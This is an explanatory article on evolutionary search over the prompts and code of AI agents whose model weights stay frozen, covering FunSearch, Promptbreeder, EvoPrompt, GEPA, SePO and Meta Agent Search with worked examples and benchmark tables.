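# Evolutionary search over the prompts and code of AI agents with frozen model weights

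## How agents can evolve while the model stays fixed

Evolutionary search over AI agents is a family of methods for improving an agent without training its model. A search program makes altered copies of the agent's prompts or code, tests them on a set of tasks, and makes further copies of those it keeps. The basic idea comes from evolutionary computation, which dates back to the 1950s. Using a large language model to write the alterations is more recent, and it lets the search work directly on plain English and ordinary code.

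A foundation model is a large neural network trained on broad data, which for the systems here is mostly text and code. Its weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the network turns an input into an output. On its own, the model answers one input at a time and retains nothing between calls. Engineers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold: prompts that state its role and task, a memory, tools such as a code interpreter, and control code that determines what happens after each output. Many papers from 2026 call the scaffold a "harness".

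Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent as a pair,

A = (θ, Σ),

where θ stands for the weights and Σ for the scaffold. They keep Σ apart from the agent's passing state, such as the conversation so far or a half-finished plan, which disappears when the task ends. An edit to Σ is different because the next task starts from it. If a search never touches the weights, the agent after t rounds of change is simply (θ, Σₜ).

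This is enough for evolution, because Σ is text. A computer can copy it exactly, and after a few lines are changed, the child inherits the rest. Selection then gives more offspring to the scaffolds that score well. Since every variant runs on the same model with the same weights, a difference in score between two variants must come from their scaffolds or from chance.

Changing Σ alone improved an agent substantially in one comparison. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) compared three search procedures that rewrote a coding agent's scaffold and left the model fixed. The original agent solved 60.0% of a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Pro, a software-engineering benchmark, and the resulting agents solved between 85.6% and 88.3%. One task is worth 1.7 points, so the ranking of the three procedures means little, but the rise of 25 points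 or more is harder to attribute to luck. One of the procedures never scored a variant on any task during its search, so its gain, at least, cannot come from selecting the variants that scored best on the test.

### One generation, step by step

The search keeps a pool of scaffolds together with their scores. A generation then goes like this:

1. The search program draws a parent Σ from the pool, usually with better odds for higher scores.
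2. A mutation operator turns the parent into a child Σ′. Here the operator is a call to a language model. The parent's text goes into the prompt with an instruction to change or improve it, sometimes alongside other variants and their scores, and the reply is the child.
3. An evaluator runs the agent (θ, Σ′) on N tasks. The child's score is typically the share of tasks it solves.
4. The child enters the pool, or the search discards it. A child that does not run at all drops out here too.

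The model that rewrites the scaffold may be the same one that runs inside it or a different one, and neither model's weights change. The third step uses most of the compute because testing M children on N tasks takes M × N full agent runs.

For a toy example, let the scaffold be a one-line prompt and the tasks ten arithmetic word problems. The scores are invented.

| Variant | Prompt | Parent | Correct out of ten |
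|---|---|---|---|
| A | Answer the question. | none | 4 |
| B | Think step by step, then answer. | none | 6 |
| C | Reply with a number only. | none | 3 |
| D | Think step by step, check the units, then answer. | B | 7 |

The search starts with A, B and C and draws B as the parent. The language model adds a clause about units to B, and the resulting prompt, D, gets seven questions right. If the pool has room for three, D replaces C and the mean score rises from 4.3 to 5.7. D copies "think step by step" word for word from B, and a later child of D will probably contain both clauses. Inheritance is only this copying of text. The model has the same weights when it answers seven questions with D as when it answered three with C.

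Ten questions are too few to show whether D is better than B. A prompt that solves 60% of such problems in the long run would get seven or more right on a random ten about 38% of the time. A search that tries hundreds of children and keeps the top scorer will therefore tend to keep some that scored well by luck. This is why the search needs a held-out test, on tasks that played no part in generating or selecting the variants.

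### Why a language model writes the changes

A much cruder mutation operator could replace individual characters. Prompt B has 32 characters, so with 95 printable characters there are 3,008 ways to replace one of them, and nearly all produce misspellings. Replacing two characters gives over four million possibilities, hardly any of which are new instructions.

*Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) makes the same point about code, where mutating individual characters leads to a combinatorial explosion. Genetic programming, the branch of evolutionary computation that evolves programs, has mostly avoided this by treating a program as a tree of larger blocks, such as a whole if/else statement. But researchers then have to choose suitable blocks for each new problem. A small random change also still tends to alter a program's function drastically, and many useful changes only work in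 combination.

In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) replaced random mutation with a language model trained on code edits from GitHub, each paired with the file before the edit and the programmer's message describing it. To compare the two methods, they introduced up to five bugs into a short function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. The first four bugs each misnamed a variable, and the fifth changed the two to a three. A single mutation had to repair every bug. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and with all five it produced no working function in 100,000 trials. The language model could still repair all five at once.

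The contest was not quite even, because the model received the message "Fixed bugs" and a comment saying what the function should do, neither of which a random operator can use. But the ability to use a description of the goal is arguably the advantage that matters here, and no tuning of random edits will supply it. General-purpose models that Lehman and colleagues only prompted did better on this test than the specialised one, so an operator of this sort needs no training of its own. They later trained the specialised model further on its own successful edits, which greatly improved the search. Because of this training, *Evolution through Large Models* is an ancestor of the frozen-model systems but not quite one of them.

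*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, which pairs an existing code model, its weights unchanged, with a program that scores candidate solutions. A person supplies the scorer and a program skeleton, and the search evolves only the function that contains the critical logic. At each step, the system typically picks two stored versions of that function, puts them into a prompt in order of score as version 0 and version 1, and has the model write version 2. It runs the new function, discards it if it fails or exceeds its time or memory limits, and otherwise stores it with its score.

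One target was the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in an n-dimensional grid, with three values per coordinate, such that no three points lie on a line. FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. Only four of 140 runs found a set of that size, and the experiments used on the order of a million samples from the model. Romera-Paredes and colleagues doubt that the model made much use of the problem's context. They see the model as a source of "diverse (syntactically correct) programs with occasionally interesting ideas". On that account, the model's guesses are far better than random, but finding a good program still depends on generating many guesses and scoring them.

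Model-written mutations also have systematic faults. *LLM-Guided Genetic Improvement* (2025) describes them as often noisy, redundant or irrelevant, and many don't run or don't change anything observable. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) studied mutation without selection. They had a model mutate small grid-navigation programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change. The median chain visited about ten distinct program structures, ignoring details such as left versus right. Randomly replacing program parts from the same starting points produced about 143.

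The result depends a lot on the set-up. The model produced about 140 structures on average when told to include "exploratory modifications", but only 1.7 when told to apply "a small mutation". Across seven models the count ranged from 1 to 225, though that comparison had no repeated runs. The programs were also written in one very small language, and nobody ran them, so the 143 random structures may have been useless. Still, a language model that repeatedly rewrites its own output will often return to a few familiar forms, so a search that needs variety presumably has to get it from another source.

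### What an archive adds

The simplest rule for the fourth step is to keep only the best variant found so far. Mouret and Clune (2015) explain in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* that most search methods rely on changes to good solutions leading to better ones. This fails on some problems because every route to a much better solution passes through worse ones. A search that keeps only the best variant then gets stuck on a local optimum, a variant that no small change improves.

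An archive is a stored set of earlier variants from which the search draws new parents, including variants that are not currently the best. Suppose prompt C, which got three answers right, had stayed in the pool. A later generation draws it, and the model rewrites it as "Think step by step, then reply with a number only", which gets nine right. C would then be a stepping stone, a variant that scores poorly itself but has better descendants. This example may overstate the benefit of an archive, since a language model could well have reached the same prompt from D in one rewrite. Scaffolds are text, so an archive takes up very little storage. Its main drawback is the number of evaluations used on the children of weak parents.

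An archive needs a rule for choosing parents. FunSearch groups programs whose scores match on every input and draws a group with probability proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the group's score and T is a number called the temperature. With T = 2, this rule gives prompts A, B and C chances of 23%, 63% and 14%. With T = 0.5, B is drawn 98% of the time, so keeping the other prompts makes little difference. FunSearch also splits its archive into "islands" that evolve separately. Every four hours it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each from the best program of a surviving island.

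*Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018) defines quality-diversity search as a search for the highest-performing solution in each behavioural niche. MAP-Elites, introduced by Mouret and Clune, does this with a grid. The user picks a performance measure, such as a robot's speed, and a few features of interest, such as its height and weight. Dividing each feature into intervals creates the grid's cells. The algorithm picks an occupied cell at random, mutates a copy of the solution in it, and measures the child's performance and features. If the cell matching the child's features is empty or holds a worse performer, the child takes that cell. Otherwise, the algorithm discards it. Each robot therefore competes only with robots of similar height and weight, which keeps the population varied.

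In the toy example, suppose the two features are whether a prompt asks for reasoning and whether it fixes the form of the answer. B and D share a cell because both ask for reasoning and leave the form open, and D replaces B. C is the only prompt in its cell, so it survives with a score of three. Its child asks for reasoning and also fixes the form, so it takes the empty fourth cell. Mouret and Clune use the term "goal switching" for cases where a mutation of one cell's occupant yields a solution for another cell. They argue that goal switching makes searching all the cells together more effective than searching each separately.

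Lehman and colleagues ran their language-model operator inside MAP-Elites. The programs described two-dimensional walking robots made of masses and springs, and the grid divided height, width and mass into twelve intervals each, for 1,728 niches. Each run started from a single hand-written program, and most runs came close to filling the grid. Each run also took 1,024,000 evaluations, which is practical for a fast physics simulation but not when one evaluation means running a coding agent on dozens of tasks. A designer also has to choose which features the grid measures, and the grid preserves only differences in those features. A separate question is whether any archive can sustain open-ended search, which keeps producing things both new and learnable without settling on an end point.

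### What the search varies, and what writes the changes

The main systems differ in what the search varies. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt vary the wording of prompts. Meta Agent Search varies workflows, meaning the code that arranges several model calls into an agent. AlphaEvolve varies programs that solve a given task, and the Darwin Gödel Machine varies the code of a coding agent. Each step in this sequence, from prompts to the code of an agent, gives the search more to change and more ways to break what it changes.

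AlphaEvolve fits the notation poorly because, like FunSearch, it mostly evolves programs that solve a task, not an agent's Σ. A scheduling rule, for example, runs and is scored without calling a language model. AlphaEvolve is still relevant here because the model that writes the changes stays frozen, the generation loop is the same, and an exact automatic scorer makes it easier to see what the loop can do. An agent's scaffold is also a program, so evolving agents requires changing the target and evaluator more than the method.

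The other distinction is whether the procedure μ that writes the changes, Σ′ = μ(Σ), can itself change. In EvoPrompt and Meta Agent Search, people write μ and the search never alters it. Promptbreeder evolves both the prompts and the instructions that tell the model how to rewrite them. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent edits its own code, so part of μ lies inside Σ, and an agent that gets better at coding may also get better at improving itself. (It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the rewrite beneficial.) Hyperagents goes further and puts the task solver and the improvement procedure into one editable program.

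If μ stays fixed, the search can find better agents but cannot become better at searching. If μ can also change, gains might compound, but so might damage, because a bad edit can ruin the procedure that would have repaired it. There is some evidence of this danger. In the coding-agent experiments on SWE-bench Pro, Ren and colleagues saw performance collapse when they removed the automatic checks confirming that a rewritten agent still ran.

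## Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt: evolving the wording of prompts

Prompts are the easiest part of a scaffold to evolve, because almost any wording will run and a small change can affect the score a lot. An early system, Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), had a language model propose prompts from example questions and answers, then kept the best ones. Repeating this cycle brought little improvement after three rounds and was abandoned. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, both from September 2023, aimed to keep improving the prompts for longer.

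### Prompts that carry their own rewriting instructions

*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) evolved a population of 50 units, each usually made up of two task prompts and one mutation prompt. The model first answers a question using the first task prompt, then receives its own reply with the second task prompt and produces the final answer. The mutation prompt is an instruction for rewriting task prompts, such as "Make a variant of the prompt." or "Modify this instruction in a way that no self-respecting LLM would!" In the few-shot version, a unit also includes two or three worked solutions that led to correct answers.

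The user gives Promptbreeder a one-sentence description of the problem. For GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, the description was "Solve the math word problem, giving your answer as an arabic numeral". Promptbreeder joins the description to a random mutation prompt and a random "thinking style", such as "Let's think step by step". The model's continuation of this text becomes a task prompt.

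Selection is by binary tournament:

1. The system draws two units at random.
2. It scores each on 100 questions sampled from the training set.
3. It copies the winner, mutates the copy and overwrites the loser with it.

Each generation pairs off the whole population, so 25 of the 50 units are replaced. Runs typically lasted 20 to 30 generations. If each unit is scored once per generation, on 100 questions, a run requires 1,000 to 1,500 scores and 100,000 to 150,000 questions. An example run in the paper has about 2,000 evaluations. The tournament is noisy. If two units answer separate batches, one with a long-run accuracy of 82% would beat one with 80% in slightly under two-thirds of comparisons.

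Fernando and colleagues count nine mutation operators in five classes, and the system picks among them at random.

| Class | Where the new text comes from |
|---|---|
| Direct | The model rewrites a task prompt as the mutation prompt directs, or ignores the parent and writes a fresh hint from the problem description |
| Estimation of distribution | The model continues a list of task prompts, taken either from the current population or from the best past members of the unit's lineage |
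| Hypermutation | The model writes a new mutation prompt and applies it to the task prompt |
| Lamarckian | The model reads a correct worked solution and guesses the instruction behind it |
| Crossover and shuffling | The system swaps in a task prompt from another unit (a 10% chance after any other mutation), or changes the worked solutions |

The Lamarckian class is named after the theory that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life. Here the acquired trait is a successful solution, which the model turns into text that can be inherited.

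Promptbreeder takes several steps to keep its population varied. When it shows the model a list of existing prompts, it leaves out any that are too similar to one already on the list. It also leaves out their scores, because in early trials the model did not understand them and merely copied entries. One operator lists the prompts from worst to best but tells the model that the order is descending, because otherwise the model mostly produced near-copies of the last entry. These precautions seem justified, since Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky later measured a similar loss of variety when a model repeatedly rewrote programs.

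The hypermutation class is what makes the system self-referential. If P is a task prompt, M a mutation prompt and + means joining two texts, ordinary mutation is

P′ = LLM(M + P).

Mutating the mutation prompt works the same way, one level up:

M′ = LLM(H + M).

H is the sentence "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:". The system immediately tries M′ on the unit's task prompt. A second operator ignores the old M and writes a new one from the problem description and a thinking style. The tournament scores the task prompts rather than M, so a mutation prompt survives if the task prompts in its unit win, even when another operator wrote them.

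One prompt that evolved on GSM8K begins "Show all your working. You should use the correct mathematical notation and vocabulary". Its numbered points, which start at III, also ask for full sentences, examples and neat, legible workings. The prompt evolved from the problem description quoted above, probably over several rounds of rewriting. It resembles the instructions on a school exam, and it is unclear why legibility would matter to a language model. The best prompt without worked solutions was little more than the word "SOLUTION".

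That prompt scored 83.9% on GSM8K with PaLM 2-L, a 2023 Google model. With the same model, APE scored 77.9%, OPRO, another automatic prompt optimiser, scored 80.2%, and Plan-and-Solve+, a hand-written prompt that asks the model to plan first, scored 60.5%. On AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra questions, Promptbreeder scored 62.2% against 45.7% for APE. It beat every other method tested on PaLM 2-L on all eight reasoning benchmarks. On a hate-speech classification task, it raised accuracy from 80% to 89% using two long prompts. But Plan-and-Solve+ involved no search, so Promptbreeder's lead over it is weak evidence of how much evolution contributed compared with simply trying many prompts.

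### Two textbook algorithms in plain English

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *EvoPrompt*, started from prompts that people had written for each task, plus some variations by a language model. GPT-3.5 then wrote all the new prompts, imitating one of two standard evolutionary algorithms. In the genetic-algorithm version, one step with a population of N prompts goes as follows:

1. Draw two parents, each with probability proportional to its score on a development set.
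2. Have the model cross them, producing a prompt with parts of both.
3. Have the model mutate the result.
4. Score the child on the development set, and repeat until there are N children.
5. Pool the N parents and N children and keep the best N.

The first step favors better prompts only weakly. In a population of ten prompts that all score between 70% and 75%, the best has little more than a one-in-ten chance of being chosen as a parent. Choosing parents uniformly at random lowered scores by only 0.7 points on average across two datasets, so most of the selection presumably happens in step 5.

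The second version imitates differential evolution, an algorithm for vectors of numbers. It takes each vector x in turn and builds a mutant

y = a + F(b − c),

where b and c are two other members of the population, a is a third (here the current best), and F is a scaling number. It then mixes the coordinates of x and y, and replaces x if the mixture scores better. A useful property is that the difference b − c shrinks as the population converges, so the changes become finer.

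Prompts cannot be subtracted, so the model compares two prompts and changes only the parts that differ. The example below shows one step, using four prompts that EvoPrompt found for Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The four prompts come from separate runs, and the rewrites are invented for illustration.

| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompts b and c | "Analyze each part of the problem logically to solve it like a detective." and "Break down the problem into steps and start solving it." |
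| 1. Find the differences | "analyze each part logically", "like a detective"; "break down into steps" |
| 2. Mutate them | "check each part in order", "like an auditor"; "divide into short stages" |
| 3. Combine with the current best, "We'll methodically work through this problem together." | We'll methodically work through this problem in short stages, like an auditor. |
| 4. Cross with x, "Break down a math task into smaller sections and solve each one." | Break down the task into short stages and work through each one like an auditor. |

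EvoPrompt would now score the last prompt and replace x with it only if it scored higher. The method keeps the wording that b and c share because both have survived selection, so what they have in common is probably useful. On Subj, where the task is to label sentences as subjective or objective, this version scored 75.55%. Letting the model change everything lowered that to 69.87%, and using a random prompt instead of the best one in step 3 lowered it to 69.82%. On text simplification, the same changes moved the score by less than half a point.

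Guo and colleagues used a population of ten prompts and ran the search for ten steps, producing 100 new prompts per run. A run requires N × T × (1 + D) model calls, where N is the population size, T is the number of steps and D is the size of the development set. With 200 development questions, that is 20,100 calls. They tested the prompts on GPT-3.5 and on Alpaca-7b, a small open model.

| Task and measure | Hand-written | APE | Genetic | Differential |
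|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven classification sets, Alpaca-7b, mean accuracy | 71.07 | 73.80 | 76.25 | 77.05 |
| Of these, Subj alone | 49.75 | 64.18 | 70.55 | 75.55 |
| Dialogue summaries, Alpaca-7b, ROUGE-1 | 35.92 | 35.44 | 38.46 | 39.46 |
| Text simplification, Alpaca-7b, SARI | 43.03 | 45.90 | 46.43 | 46.21 |
| Big-Bench Hard, GPT-3.5, mean accuracy | 71.49 | 71.85 | 74.18 | 75.03 |

ROUGE and SARI compare the model's text with reference texts that people wrote. More than half of the classification gain comes from Subj, where the hand-written prompt did no better than guessing between the two labels. The Big-Bench Hard result does not come from a clean held-out test, because Guo and colleagues took the development questions from the test set. The GPT-3.5 figures also come from a single run.

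Some of the winning prompts don't describe their task well. The "math task" prompt in the worked example was the best found for recognising humorous edits to film and band names. The best prompt for sorting questions by topic includes an instruction to give answers that non-native English speakers can understand, yet it scored 68.0%, compared with 50.6% for the hand-written instruction.

Newer models have long superseded PaLM 2, GPT-3.5 and Alpaca, so all these scores are out of date. Alpaca in particular seems to have needed a lot of help to understand what task a prompt described. The designs have lasted better, and later systems changed mainly what the model reads before it writes a new prompt.

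### Learning from the traces of failed runs

EvoPrompt's model writes new prompts from existing ones, without any information about how those prompts fail. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) adds this information. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, runs the agent on a small batch of training tasks and records the full trace, including the reasoning, the tool calls and their outputs. It also records any text the evaluator produces, such as a compiler's error message. A language model then reads the current prompt, the trace, the score and this feedback, and writes a new prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same batch, GEPA scores it on a separate validation set and adds it to the pool. If an agent has several prompts, GEPA revises them one at a time.

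The resulting prompts are much more informative than Promptbreeder's. One agent answers questions by searching twice for documents, and the original prompt for its second search was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." The evolved prompt explains that the first search usually finds documents about only one of the things in the question, tells the model to search for what is missing instead of paraphrasing the question, and includes an example about the population of Madeira.

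GEPA chooses parents by looking at validation examples one by one. For each example it finds the prompts with the highest score. It then discards any of these that another prompt dominates, meaning that the other is at least as good on every example and better on at least one. The remaining prompts form the Pareto front, and GEPA draws a parent from it with probability proportional to the number of examples on which the prompt is best. Here is a small case with invented scores:

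| Prompt | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Mean | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 75% |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 25% |
| R | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0% |
| S | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.78 | 0% |

Q has a poor average but scores best on example 4, so it gets a quarter of the draws. R ties with P on the first example, but P dominates it. S has the highest mean, and GEPA would return it if the search ended now, but it is never a parent because it is not the best on any single example. This cannot happen when answers are scored only as right or wrong, because every prompt that solves an example then ties for best on it. The rule works rather like the grid of MAP-Elites with one cell per validation example, so the designer doesn't have to choose features.

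In a test on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, choosing parent prompts from the Pareto front raised the average score by 12.4 points. Always rewriting the prompt with the best average raised it by 6.1 points, and keeping the top four prompts raised it by 5.1. The simpler rules achieved up to about half the gain, but the choice of parents clearly mattered in this test.

Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights. GRPO always had 24,000 rollouts, where one rollout is one run of the system on one task plus its scoring.

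| Benchmark (Qwen3 8B) | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
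| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| Mean | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

GEPA won on five of the six with about a sixth of the rollouts on average. The paper's headline figure of up to 35 times fewer rollouts matches IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. That comparison favors GEPA because GRPO ended below its starting score there. Rollout counts also exclude the calls in which a model reads traces and writes prompts, though GEPA used most of its rollouts for validation rather than learning. Reinforcement learning was clearly better on AIME-2025, possibly because a prompt can specify what a task requires, as in the two-search example, but can't do as much to improve a model's skill at hard mathematics.

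Agrawal and colleagues also reversed the score so that GEPA searched for a prompt that lowered accuracy while keeping the task and answer format. The resulting prompt included trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and it cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. Most responses ended with the literal answer placeholder instead of a number. The performance of newer models can still depend heavily on wording, even if they follow instructions better.

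### Evolving the prompt writer

GEPA never changes its own instructions for reading traces and writing prompts. *SePO* (Tao, Wu and Wong, 2026) calls the component that does this job the prompt agent and includes its system prompt in the population. A system prompt is the standing instruction a model receives before any particular task.

SePO has two stages, called "pre-training" and "fine-tuning" although no weights change in either. In the first, the prompt agent rewrites its own system prompt. Each new version is scored by how much a task agent's accuracy rises after the prompt agent uses that version to rewrite the task agent's prompt. In the second stage, the prompt agent keeps the best version fixed and uses it to evolve a task agent's prompt. Both stages keep an archive of prompts and add a child if it scores about as well as its parent or better. A prompt is more likely to be chosen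 as a parent if it has a higher score and fewer children. One with five children is about half as likely to be chosen as an equally good one with none.

Each stage produces only ten children. The main experiments used DeepSeek-V3.2 for the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the prompt agent, with results averaged over five runs.

| Method | AIME'25 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPQA | MBPP | Sudoku | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
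| Hand-written prompt | 57.55 | 37.30 | 76.46 | 91.20 | 96.95 | 71.89 |
| SePO | 64.22 | 43.39 | 78.18 | 96.20 | 99.90 | 76.38 |
| SePO, prompt agent not evolved | 62.81 | 39.76 | 76.21 | 95.95 | 99.95 | 74.94 |
| SePO, no archive | 57.24 | 41.58 | 73.74 | 91.10 | 99.55 | 72.64 |

ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual puzzles, GPQA of graduate-level science questions and MBPP of short programming tasks. Evolving the prompt agent accounted for 1.4 of the 4.5 points gained. Replacing the archive with a search that always continues from the latest prompt lost 3.7 points, so the archive contributed more than evolving the prompt agent. The evolved prompt agent also helped on Sudoku, which was not a first-stage task, but a hand-written prompt agent did equally well. Two other automatic optimisers, TextGrad and MetaSPO, averaged slightly below the hand-written prompt. Tao and colleagues did not compare SePO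 with Promptbreeder or GEPA.

The first stage cost $37.14 in model calls, and its result served all five tasks. The second cost between $2.41 and $15.51 per task.

### How far the self-reference goes

Fernando and colleagues describe Promptbreeder as improving the way it improves prompts. Tao and colleagues object that H, the instruction for rewriting mutation prompts, is hand-written and never evolves, so the self-reference stops one level above the mutation prompts. SePO removes that limit by using the same text at both levels, but much of the search procedure stays outside the self-improvement loop in all of these systems.

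| Part of the search | EvoPrompt | Promptbreeder | GEPA | SePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task prompt | evolves | evolves | evolves | evolves |
| Instruction for rewriting it | fixed | evolves | fixed | evolves in stage one |
| Instruction for rewriting that instruction | none | fixed | none | same text as above |
| Choice of parents and survivors | fixed | fixed | fixed | fixed |
| Evaluator | fixed | fixed | fixed | fixed |

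Promptbreeder is self-referential only in that it changes its own mutation prompts. The rest of the procedure μ is fixed, including the tournament size, how often it applies each operator and how many questions it tests each prompt on. Fernando and colleagues acknowledge that the order in which the prompts run is also fixed.

Removing any of Promptbreeder's self-referential operators worsened results in nearly all cases, but the most valuable one was the rewording of the problem description at the start of a run, which creates variety before any selection has taken place. The evidence from SePO that self-reference helps is more direct, because its evolved prompt agent writes better prompts than its hand-written predecessor. This is only one step of improvement in the agent that writes the prompts, and it doesn't show that the gains grow from one generation to the next.

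Keeping the evaluator fixed prevents the search from raising scores by editing the evaluator instead of improving the prompts. The case for keeping the selection rule fixed is less clear, and systems that rewrite their own code, such as Hyperagents, allow more of the procedure to change.

### Whether evolved prompts work on other models

A prompt evolved on one model may not improve another. Agrawal and colleagues evolved prompts on Qwen3 8B and ran them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini, a stronger model from a different company. The average over the six benchmarks rose by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts that GEPA evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini itself, so about three quarters of the gain carried over. On HoVer, the Qwen3 8B prompts scored higher than those evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini (54.67 against 51.67). However, half of the total gain came from HotpotQA, while IFBench rose by only about two points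 and LiveBench-Math by about one.

This result covers only one pair of models in one direction, and an older result is less encouraging. Guo and colleagues tried a reasoning prompt that APE had found for InstructGPT on the closely related GPT-3.5. It raised the Big-Bench Hard average only from 71.49 to 71.85, though the tasks had changed as well as the model. The kind of prompt may explain the difference. GEPA's prompts mostly state facts about the task, which hold for any model that can read them. APE's prompt was a single encouraging sentence about working step by step, and the prompt "SOLUTION" contains no information about the task, so any benefit presumably depends on how a particular model reacts to the wording.

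Tao and colleagues describe evolved system prompts as model-agnostic, but they don't test whether prompts evolved with one pair of models work with another. When they switched to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview for the tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 as the prompt agent, they ran the search again, and the average score rose from 67.95 to 70.08. This supports the claim that the search method works with different models.

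## Meta Agent Search: a fixed designer that writes new agent workflows

Promptbreeder can never add a third model call or a check on the answer, because its workflow is fixed. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, opened this part of the scaffold to search. They treat the design of agents as an optimisation problem with three parts:

- The search space is the set of agents that the method can represent.
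- The search algorithm decides which agents to try next, and has to divide its effort between refining good designs and trying unfamiliar ones.
- The evaluation function scores each agent. Hu and colleagues used accuracy or a similar measure on validation questions, but it could also count cost, speed or safety.

### Why write agents as code

Several earlier systems represented a workflow as a graph, with model calls as nodes and the flow of text as edges. They searched over the connections and usually kept other components, such as the tools, fixed. A programming language like Python can in principle express any computation, so a search over code covers prompts, tools, loops and branches at once. This guarantees only that the search space contains a good agent, so the practical arguments of Hu and colleagues are probably more important. Language models have been trained on much more code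 than custom graph notation, code can call existing libraries, and people can read the result.

The designer starts with a framework of under 100 lines of code that handles calls to the model. Each call has a role, an instruction, a temperature (how random the output is) and named output fields. The designer writes a single function, `forward`, which takes a task and returns an answer.

### How the search works

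Hu and colleagues built the Meta Agent Search algorithm on this framework. Its designer, which they call the meta-agent, is GPT-4o with a fixed set of instructions.

1. The search fills an archive with hand-designed agents and their scores. One is chain-of-thought, which asks the model to reason step by step. Another is Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and corrects its own answer.
2. The meta-agent reads the whole archive and a description of the task. It writes down an idea for an "interestingly new" agent, a name and the code.
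3. It reviews the draft twice. In the first review it compares the draft with the archive, looks for bugs, and replaces the idea if it isn't new enough. In the second it checks the code against a list of common mistakes.
4. The search runs the new agent on the validation questions. If the code crashes, the meta-agent reads the error message and tries to repair it, up to five times.
5. The agent enters the archive with its score, and the cycle repeats, for 25 or 30 iterations in all.

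Meta Agent Search keeps every earlier design in an archive, and the meta-agent can build on any of them when it writes the next one. There is no separate step for choosing parents or removing weak designs, so any selection happens as the meta-agent reads the archive. The meta-agent receives each design's score but, unlike GEPA's prompt writer, no record of where the agent went wrong.

### One discovered agent

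One set of tasks came from ARC, the visual puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one into the other and apply it to a new grid. The agents wrote the rule as a program, which the framework could test on the example pairs. The best one, which the meta-agent named "Structured Feedback and Ensemble Agent", works as follows:

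1. The model writes five candidate programs independently.
2. The agent runs each program on the examples and drops any that solves none of them.
3. For each surviving program, one call gives the sort of feedback a human reviewer might give. Three more calls comment as experts on efficiency, readability and simplicity.
4. The model rewrites each program three times using the feedback. The agent tests every rewrite and accepts it if it solves at least one example.
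5. The agent ranks the programs by the number of examples solved and shows the top three to a final call, which writes the program that produces the answer.

The agent makes up to 41 model calls per puzzle, compared with one for chain-of-thought. A line in its code meant to remove repetition from the feedback splits it into single words, discards the duplicates and joins the rest in arbitrary order, so the model rewrites its programs using a jumbled list of words. The agent still won, which suggests that testing on the examples contributed more to its success than the expert advice did.

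The design developed over several iterations. An agent in iteration 3 drafted several answers, refined them and combined the best. Varied feedback, expert reviewers and human-like feedback appeared in iterations 5, 11 and 12, in agents that did not immediately score well. Hu and colleagues regard these as stepping stones. That is a plausible reading of one run, but it doesn't show that the search needed the archive to reach the design.

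### Scores and transfer

All the agents, including the hand-designed ones, ran on GPT-3.5 to save money. The ARC experiment used 20 validation and 60 test puzzles, all from the easy set and with grids no larger than five by five. GPQA had 32 validation and 166 test questions, and the other benchmarks had 128 and 800. The table gives test scores with 95% confidence intervals.

| Benchmark | Best hand-designed agent | Prompt search (OPRO) | Meta Agent Search | Meta Agent Search, empty archive at start |
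|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading, F1) | 65.8 ± 0.9 | 69.1 ± 0.9 | 79.4 ± 0.8 | 73.9 ± 0.9 |
| MGSM (maths in several languages) | 39.0 ± 3.4 | 30.6 ± 3.2 | 53.4 ± 3.5 | 67.5 ± 3.3 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 65.9 ± 3.2 | 67.6 ± 3.2 | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 68.5 ± 3.3 |
| GPQA (science) | 31.6 ± 3.2 | 32.9 ± 3.2 | 34.6 ± 3.2 | 32.7 ± 3.2 |
| ARC | 8.0 ± 3.2 | not run | 13.7 ± 3.9 | not run |

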